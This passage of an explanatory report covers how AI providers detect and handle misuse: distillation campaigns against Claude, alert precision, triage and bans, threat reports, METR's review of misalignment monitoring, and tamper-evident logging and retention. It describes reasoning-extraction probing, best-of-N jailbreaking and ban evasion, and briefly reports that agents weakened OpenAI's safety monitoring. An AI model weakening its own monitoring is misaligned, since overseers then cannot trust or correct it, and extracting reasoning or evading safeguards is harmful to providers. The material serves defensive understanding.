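| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These totals are enormous, but the traffic from each account may not be. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. This is far more than a person would type, but normal for a business application. Xiaomi's 400,000 requests came from more than 1,500 accounts, an average of about 13 per account per day. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than 6 per account per day. A per-account limit low enough to catch Xiaomi's or Moonshot's requests would also stop ordinary users.

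Alibaba's requests were easier to recognise because its software added the same instruction to each one, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Investigators who know such an instruction can search for its exact wording. After Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same resellers. Anthropic therefore tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one by one.

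Searching for repeated prompts works less well when the requests come from real people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's replies to the customers, and kept exchanges for training. One of Moonshot's customers was an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, who believed he was using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Because he was doing real work, his requests would have looked like ordinary use. In these cases, the copied model's provider has to rely more on how the accounts were registered and paid for, and on any attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

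Attempts to extract a model's reasoning can be easy to spot. One company sent more than twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A provider that logs failed attempts could have noticed the tests before that campaign began.

A provider's logs do not always identify the company copying its model. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from other people's use of Claude. In such a case, the logs would contain only the original users' requests.

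Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the attributions depend largely on logs that outsiders can't examine. The evidence it describes for the February cases includes request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and MiniMax traffic whose timing matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A quick switch is weak evidence on its own, since many honest customers also try a new model on its first day.

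### The US accusation and China's reply

In April, the White House accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September, NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) made a more detailed accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

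The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, for traffic on the scale of a large business, and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. A personal subscription that is active 23 hours a day probably has several users. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists further signs from the same document, including similar registration details, frequent switching between models, and up to millions of queries on one topic. It also warns that a large business customer or a benchmarking project could look much the same. A customer wrongly suspected of copying could find it hard to discover the mistake, because the agencies recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected copiers without telling them.

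One provider may see only part of a campaign. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, describes central systems that send each request through whichever provider, cloud service or reseller is available and has quota left. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records. SecureWorld points out that the agencies don't say who would organise this or what legal protection the participants would have.

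Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report, but this is not fully independent confirmation. The agencies drew partly on industry disclosures, and their account of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours repeats a detail Anthropic published in February. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. Some of the agencies' dates are also inconsistent. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released it in September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

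China's foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to its own strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had instead defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story. A US official said the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

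They are right that distillation is a standard technique, and it is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is mainly about its scale, breaches of the providers' terms, and ways of evading their restrictions. Logs can provide good evidence of fake accounts and resellers, but they can't show that anyone trained a model on the replies, or how much it helped. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

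Distillation can also involve far too few requests for these detectors to flag. Reuters describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model. Alibaba's campaign against Claude sent about 600 times as many requests on its busiest day.

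## From an alert to a decision

A monitor's alert is a reason to look more closely at a conversation. Before a provider acts on an alert, someone has to check whether it is correct and decide what to do. The amount of work this takes depends mostly on how rare misuse is.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are correct, so precision is about 0.9%.

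The general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. When π is as small as 0.0001, f matters far more than r. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1.0%, whereas a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%.

The provider can also add a second stage, such as a stronger language model that reads only the flagged conversations. If this stage keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, the formula becomes

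precision = πr₁r₂ / (πr₁r₂ + (1 − π)f₁f₂),

where the small numbers refer to the two stages. If one reviewer can read 100 cases a day, the staff needed changes as follows:

| Reviewers read | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every conversation | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| The monitor's alerts | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 101 |
| Alerts that pass the second stage | 86 | 200 | 30% | 3 |

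With the monitor alone, each reviewer would find about one harmful conversation a day among 99 false alarms, and might well start to skim. Adding the second stage would raise the number of harmful conversations each reviewer finds to about 30 a day. However, the second stage would also drop four or five harmful conversations that the monitor had caught.

The example optimistically assumes that the two stages err independently, so that error rates measured on ordinary conversations also hold for those the monitor has already flagged. When one model misclassifies a security tester's question as an attack, another often will too. If the second stage kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, about 2,000 would remain, precision would be 4%, and the provider would need 21 reviewers.

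### Turning alerts into cases

Security teams call the next step triage, which means sorting alerts by urgency and deciding which ones to investigate. It usually starts with merging related alerts into one case. The fraudster who asks for two hundred fake hotel messages might set off forty alerts in an afternoon. A reviewer who gets them together saves time and can see a pattern that no single alert shows. The provider can merge alerts that share an account, a key, a payment method or a cluster of similar prompts. If it merges too freely, it may treat a reseller's dozen unrelated customers as one offender.

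The provider then has to decide which case to read first. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 that Anthropic developed to rank people who use its models for hacking. The score combines three signals: the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Anthropic adds the signals instead of multiplying them as traditional risk formulas do, so a zero on one signal doesn't make the whole score zero. Suppose somebody with clear criminal intent has written working malware but has no known victim, and a reviewer rates the three signals 8, 8 and 0 out of 10. The product is 0, but the sum is 16 out of 30, which keeps the case in the queue while there is still time to prevent an attack. However, the sum doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

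Next, the reviewer reads the earlier messages, any tool calls, and the account's history, and checks whether the model refused. The reviewer looks for other explanations as well as for proof of guilt. The user may be a novelist or a security tester with a contract. A hidden instruction may have hijacked the agent, or a thief may be using the account. Under zero data retention, the provider's staff can't read these records, so the customer has to.

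To confirm a violation, the reviewer should be able to point to a passage and the rule it breaks. It makes sense to have a second person check before the provider does anything drastic. The reviewer should then record the passage, the rule, the explanations considered and the decision. Whoever handles an appeal will need this record, and the provider can use it to calculate precision. Records of dismissed alerts, such as the 200 false alarms in the example, are also useful because they show what kind of harmless conversation both stages wrongly flag.

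### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to refuse one request. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks prohibited activity such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. A mistaken refusal denies an innocent user one answer, so a provider can reasonably refuse without waiting for human review, although attackers learn from refusals.

A provider that is unsure about a user can switch them to a weaker model. OpenAI gets much the same effect by temporarily withdrawing its strongest hacking models. The user can still get help with ordinary work while the provider investigates.

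Another option is to check who the user is. This suits computer security, where the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic sends riskier requests of this kind through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets people doing defensive work keep using its models. Such checks will probably be hardest on students and hobbyists, who may have no employer to vouch for them. Even a verified professional can misuse the access or have the account stolen.

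Anthropic may warn users who violate its policies, or suspend or permanently close their accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to business customers who connect their own software to Claude depend on the level of violations across the whole account. One fraudster among the furniture shop's customers could therefore lead to a warning for the shop. Some banned users come back by opening new accounts. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI banned the existing accounts of a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, and also blocked new registrations.

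None of these measures helps people the user has already harmed. If an attacker's conversations contain a company's stolen passwords, the provider may be the only outsider who knows about the break-in, and a quick warning would let the company change the passwords. Under ISO/IEC 42001, organisations should plan how to tell users about incidents, but the victims may never have used the AI system. They may also mistake an unexpected e-mail about stolen passwords for phishing.

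Finally, the provider can tell the authorities. For images of child sexual abuse, this decision is often nearly mechanical. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports between January and June 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases. In 12,614 of them, the evidence came from matching an upload's digital fingerprint to that of a known image. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. The decision is less mechanical for threats of violence, because reviewers have no list of known cases to compare them with.

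### Mistaken bans and appeals

A mistaken ban can badly harm a business that relies on the account. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a software developer's blog post, cites reports of whole companies losing access to Claude. The post argues that access, administrators' controls, appeals and billing may not stay consistent with one another after a ban.

A banned user can appeal by logging in to Claude with the banned account and filling in a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team then reviews the case. Banned users can delete their accounts and usually export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. A member in good standing of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can request a review. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal, which matters to a company that can't work in the meantime.

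Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals. The figures for late 2025 come from Anthropic's January edition of the same page and, for appeals, from the blog post:

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

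Bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it became more willing to correct them.

More than 0.37% of the bans in 2026 may have been mistaken, because about 96% of banned users didn't appeal. If those users had been innocent as often as the successful appeals suggest, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. The true number is probably much lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous period or still await an answer.

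The 11.4 million bans are not all separate cases of harmful use. Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve, and thousands of bans can involve the same reseller.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitors flagged a teenager's ChatGPT account for possible links to violence. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

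On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, DW reported. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the attack.

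OpenAI defended itself by saying it had followed its rule, which required an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The company had found no evidence of active planning. There are good reasons for a strict rule. People write violent fiction and tell chatbots about angry fantasies they never act on. If every such conversation could lead to a police visit, innocent people would face frightening encounters, and some who needed help might stop talking about their thoughts. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* presents the dispute as one between public safety and protection from corporate and government surveillance.

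The case for telling the police is that OpenAI had more than an automated alert. Its own employees had read the conversations and worried about a real attack, and the company considered the violation serious enough for a ban. The police might have been able to combine the conversations with facts that OpenAI lacked, such as earlier complaints or access to guns. The ban offered little protection. OpenAI could no longer monitor her through that account, and it later disclosed that she had a second one.

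Canadian officials were angry. OpenAI had met representatives of the province the day after the shooting without mentioning the flagged conversations. Federal ministers called a later meeting with the company "disappointing". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, eventually apologised for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

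On 26 February, OpenAI said it would have sent the conversations to the police under its revised referral policy (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, the company said it would refer the account if it discovered it today.

Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. The public knows about this account because an attack followed, but doesn't know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed whose owners never hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with detailed descriptions of violence, and five of the owners later attack somebody. If the company refers all 10,000 to the police, they have to look into 9,995 people who would not have attacked anyone. If it refers only the 100 that worry reviewers most, and these include two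 of the five, it still makes 98 mistaken referrals and misses three attackers. People who agree on these figures could still disagree about when to refer an account, because they may differ on how much harm a mistaken referral does and how often the police could prevent an attack.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Providers also publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. The team summarised what each account did and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

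Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. For example, 560 of them (67%) used it to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others on the same network). Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of this difference may come from the scoring method, because Anthropic gives such techniques a high weight.

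The number of techniques a user employed was a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.27. The espionage group of 2025 received the maximum score of 100, though it used 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. It differed from them in having software that let Claude chain the steps of an attack together with little human help. A reviewer who ranked cases by the number of techniques would have put this group well down the list. Anthropic is now developing signals for long sequences of autonomous steps, which the catalogue doesn't yet cover.

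Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this rise as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed.

Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use the service in each half-year. In the first half, the provider catches 40% of the low-risk attackers and 20% of the higher-risk ones, so 200 of its 600 cases, or 33%, are higher-risk. In the second half, it still catches 40% of the low-risk attackers but 50% of the higher-risk ones. Now 500 of its 900 cases, or 56%, are higher-risk, although the mix of attackers hasn't changed.

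These detection rates are invented, and the study contains some evidence of a real change. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. But a change in detection could also produce this pattern. Anthropic also chose the 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail about them, which probably favours heavy users of Claude. It has since expanded its monitors to catch the techniques associated with high scores, so a repeat of the study would probably find more of them even if attackers behaved as before.

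### Google's and OpenAI's threat reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to systems in which several AI agents work together. Kidwai's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) lists four such systems from the report: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. The attacker supplies a target and an objective, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents. These agents look for exposed files, test login pages and password resets, and change their network address when a security system blocks them.

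Attackers exploited more than 20 zero-day vulnerabilities in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix. The increase fits Google's account, but the count doesn't show how many of these attacks involved AI, and a single month may be unusual.

Google has an advantage over a company that sees only its own model's traffic. Google Threat Intelligence Group said in May that its reports also draw on work by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which goes to victims' premises and examines their systems after a break-in. Mandiant's investigators can find traces of an attack that used another company's model, or one that Google's monitors missed. But somebody has to notice the break-in before calling Mandiant.

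OpenAI's report of 8 October, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, covers two influence operations, a Russian one it calls "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it calls "Bogus Bylines". The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under invented authors' names. The Russian one ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

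The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign's content. A monitor that looked only for propaganda would have missed much of this evidence, because the reports were ordinary office writing about a covert campaign. The reports also don't reliably measure the campaign's success, since people often exaggerate their achievements to a boss. OpenAI shared information about both operations with the authorities.

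An operation that uses a model mainly for paperwork must produce its propaganda elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models.

### Why these reports cannot show recall

Recall depends partly on how many cases were missed, and all three companies report only the cases that somebody caught. If Anthropic had missed 100 accounts similar to the 832 in its study, its recall for such accounts would be 89%. If it had missed 10,000, recall would be 8%. The published study would look the same in both cases. A rise in the number of bans doesn't show that recall has improved, since it could come from more misuse, better detection or a lower threshold.

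A provider could look for missed cases by reading a random sample of conversations that its monitor didn't flag. In the example at the start of this section, the monitor misses 10 harmful conversations among 989,911 unflagged ones. On average, a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 conversations to find one missed case, which would take 990 working days at 100 a day.

Tip-offs let a provider estimate its recall, the share of misuse it catches, with less work. If another company names 20 abusive accounts and the provider had already flagged 12, its recall on those accounts was 60%. This check is useful, but the other company's cases may be easier or harder to detect than average. The provider can also plant test cases, but these measure recall only for the kinds of misuse that its testers think of.

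Outsiders have even less evidence, because a company chooses which examples to publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem with a different kind of monitoring. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. METR's doubts therefore concern misbehaviour by models rather than misuse by customers.

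METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

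## Storing logs: tampering, retention and privacy

A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation relies on the log to show what happened. An intruder or an employee with something to hide may have altered it, or the provider may already have deleted the relevant part. Keeping more text for longer makes it less likely that evidence will be missing, but it also increases how much a thief could steal or a court could demand.

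### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called the text's hash. Anyone can compute the hash quickly, but with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit hashes.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

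where eᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function and ‖ means writing one thing after the other. The first record has no predecessor, so the operator picks a starting value h₀, such as zero.

Suppose the furniture shop logs lookups of orders 7731, 7732 and 7755. SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, so let H be a toy function that divides its input by 97 and keeps the remainder, written with two digits. Starting from 00, the chain is:

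| Record | Order | Input to H | Hash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7731 | 007731 | 68 |
| 2 | 7732 | 687732 | 02 |
| 3 | 7755 | 027755 | 13 |

An employee looks up order 7732, which belongs to a stranger, and later changes the order number in record 2 to 7731. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets H(687731) = 01 for that record, but the log has 02. If the employee replaces the 02 with 01, the hash in record 3 no longer matches, because H(017755) is 04 and the log has 13. The employee then has to replace that hash and every later one.

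A computer can do this for a million records in seconds, so the chain alone doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole log. To catch the employee, the auditor needs a copy of the last hash, 13, in a place the employee can't reach. A real log also needs a cryptographic hash function, because with the toy one the employee could change 7732 to 7829, which is 97 higher, without changing any of the hashes.

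### What the chain does not prove

An intruder might delete record 3 instead of editing record 2. The remaining hashes, 68 and 02, still form a valid chain, so the operator could detect the deletion only with a copy of the hash 13 kept elsewhere. The operator has to make such copies often. If the shop sends its latest hash to an outside store every hour, an intruder who breaks in at 14:40 can rewrite everything since 14:00 without creating a mismatch with any copy.

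The chain also can't show that the shop recorded every event. If a developer's program calls the model directly without writing to the log, the log has no gap for an auditor to find. The auditor needs an independent count, such as the provider's usage figures. If the shop's log has 5,000 model calls for Tuesday and the provider counted 5,040, either some calls bypassed the log or somebody else used the shop's key.

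The chain also does not ensure that a record is true. If a hijacked application logs a successful lookup as a failure, the chain will preserve the false record.

### Who can write, and who can delete

The application needs permission to add records, but not to change or delete them. The shop should keep the log in a separate account with different administrators, so that an intruder who takes over the web server can add false records but can't remove the true ones. Some cloud storage has a write-once setting that prevents anyone, including the administrator, from altering a file before a set date. An intruder may find it easier to turn off logging than to forge records, so turning it off should raise an alert in the separate account. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, so an operator has to consider that the agent itself might interfere with the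 log.

Encryption gives intruders another way to destroy evidence. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes an arrangement in which a customer creates a key in its own Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and Anthropic uses it to encrypt some of the data that Claude stores. The customer can audit the key's use and withdraw Anthropic's access, but if somebody deletes the key, Anthropic can't recover the data. An intruder who can delete the key could therefore make months of records unreadable without touching the log, so very few people should be able to delete it.

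### Deleting text without breaking the chain

At some point the shop has to delete its customers' conversations. If the records in the hash chain contain the full text, an auditor can't recompute their hashes after the deletion, so a legitimate deletion looks like tampering.

The shop can avoid this by putting only the metadata and a hash of the text in the chain:

eᵢ = metadata ‖ H(s ‖ text),

where s is a long random number that the shop stores beside the text. While the text exists, anyone with access can check that it matches its hash. After 30 days the shop deletes the text and s, and the chain still holds together.

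The random number s is necessary because short texts are easy to guess. If a deleted four-digit order number had been hashed on its own, an attacker could hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Deleting s as well prevents this. The metadata remains, however, and "customer c-1029" is still personal data if the shop can look up who that is.

### A leak and a court order

A provider's log collects in one place what people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, along with the passwords and unreleased code that programmers paste in.

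In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Wiz also found that outsiders could take control of the database, so an intruder could probably have changed the log as well as copied it. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported the problem.

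A court can also order a company to keep its logs or hand them over. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of how its models reproduced their articles. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, but in November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

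The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no text of theirs to keep. OpenAI intended to keep everyone else's text for no more than 30 days, but a court could override that limit in a case unrelated to those users.

### Choosing a retention period

A provider that handles a million conversations a day stores 30 million if it keeps the text for 30 days, and 7 million if it keeps it for a week. A theft of the stored text would expose about four times as many conversations under the longer period.

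But an attacker can get around a short retention period by spreading out his questions. Consider the user who looks suspicious after asking fifteen questions that attackers are twice as likely as other users to ask. If he asks one every three days, a 30-day log never contains more than ten of them. A monitor using that log would put the chance that he is an attacker at about 9%, compared with 77% if it had all fifteen.

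One compromise is to delete the text but keep the monitor's verdicts. Anthropic does this even for customers with zero data retention, keeping its safety classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy. Old verdicts can show that an account repeatedly comes close to violating the policy. They don't help if the monitor classified every request as harmless, as can happen when an attacker carefully splits an attack across several requests.

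Most companies end up with several retention periods. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists 30 days for text from its most capable models, and up to two years for conversations that its safety systems flag. Transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines can last six years unless the employer sets a shorter period. A company that remembers only the 30-day period could be surprised in a lawsuit to find that older records still exist. Some laws also set a minimum period for keeping logs.

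### The 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5

Banks, hospitals and law firms had often bought AI services on condition that the provider kept none of their text. Anthropic stopped offering these terms for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the provider keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Business customers could still use older models under the old terms.

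Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording a prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards.

A customer with zero data retention could turn on 30-day storage for just one workspace, a separate area within its account. Without this storage, it got an error message when it tried to use Fable 5. AWS also blocks such requests on Bedrock.

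By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If the automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. Anthropic calls this log "tamper-proof", but a hash chain alone wouldn't make it so. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

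The launch also showed that a permission can stay in place after it is no longer needed. On 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US export-control directive. Some Bedrock customers had already turned on `provider_data_share` for their whole account. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that they had to restore the zero-retention default themselves, even though they could no longer use the models. Fable 5 later became available again.

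### Why customers objected

In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be "unpopular with customers" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. The company still called retention "essential" for catching attacks that span several requests.

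Many of the objections were practical. A bank that lets a new supplier store its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers objected to Anthropic doing the review but not to review itself. Their own staff already had the clearance and training to do it.

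The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a supplier store personal data for a limited time if there is a legal basis and a suitable contract. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore too general when it reports that storing the data would violate the GDPR, although a particular firm might well fail to meet these conditions.

Microsoft, which sells access to Claude, limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention rule, according to a headline listed with TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

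On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the text in the customer's own cloud storage. More than 100 customers helped design it, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security notes that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so a small company may find the result less convenient.

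The system wasn't ready yet, so in the meantime Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This meant giving up cross-request monitoring of those customers for some months, although Anthropic had called it essential in August. AWS offers this interim arrangement on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. Anthropic may have considered large regulated companies a low risk, but keys stolen from them are as useful to an attacker as keys stolen from any other customer.

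The first customers got the new system on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), and it is now in public beta.

### Where the text goes under the new system

Suppose a bank uses Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic and keeps its files in Amazon's cloud. One of its programmers has accidentally published a key, and a thief is using it to look for weaknesses in other companies' servers.

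1. **Storage.** Anthropic's servers answer the thief's request, then transfer the prompt and the reply to the bank's Amazon storage. After the transfer, Anthropic keeps no copy. The bank has to keep the text for 30 days.
2. **Keys.** The stored text is unreadable without an encryption key, which the bank controls.
3. **Monitoring.** Anthropic's automated system reads a rolling window of the bank's traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database.
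4. **Alert.** If the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the bank can collect from its storage or feed into the software that handles its other security alerts. As Pogorelec reports, a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses.
5. **Investigation.** The bank's own security staff look up the conversations, discover that no employee wrote them, and cancel the key.

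Anthropic's software can still read text encrypted with the bank's key, because the monitor has to read it to work. Anthropic promises that nobody on its side reads the text. The bank can check the record of how its key was used, but that record doesn't show what happened to the text inside Anthropic's systems afterwards.

The arrangement depends on the seller. If the bank uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock, or on the version of Google's service that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the text never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft's service was planned but not yet available in late November.

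Customer-owned storage, the customer's own key and fully automated review are also three separate options, so "using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards" can mean different things. With all three, a direct customer of Anthropic has the arrangement in the last column:

| | Older zero retention | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text after the reply | Deleted, unless flagged | Stored by Anthropic | Stored by the customer |
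| Encryption key | None needed for deleted text | Anthropic's, or the customer's on request | The customer's |
| What the monitor reads | Each request separately | Up to 30 days of requests | A rolling window of requests |
| Who investigates | Anthropic, with little text | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's staff |

### What each side gains and gives up

The customer can use the strongest models without handing its records to another company. It also gets alerts about its stolen keys and misbehaving agents, which it might otherwise have missed. Anthropic charges nothing extra, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

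Staff probably cost more, because somebody at the bank now has to read the alerts, and a monitor that looks for rare events produces many false alarms. A bank that already has a security team can take on this work, but the furniture shop would struggle to.

According to Anthropic's API documentation, customers under the new system also can't submit requests in batches or run agents on Anthropic's managed service. Other features still work but fall outside the arrangement. For example, if a programmer has Claude run code on Anthropic's servers, the request may not be blocked, and Anthropic may keep the session's data for up to 30 days. A programmer at the bank could therefore accidentally break its promise to clients that no supplier stores their data.

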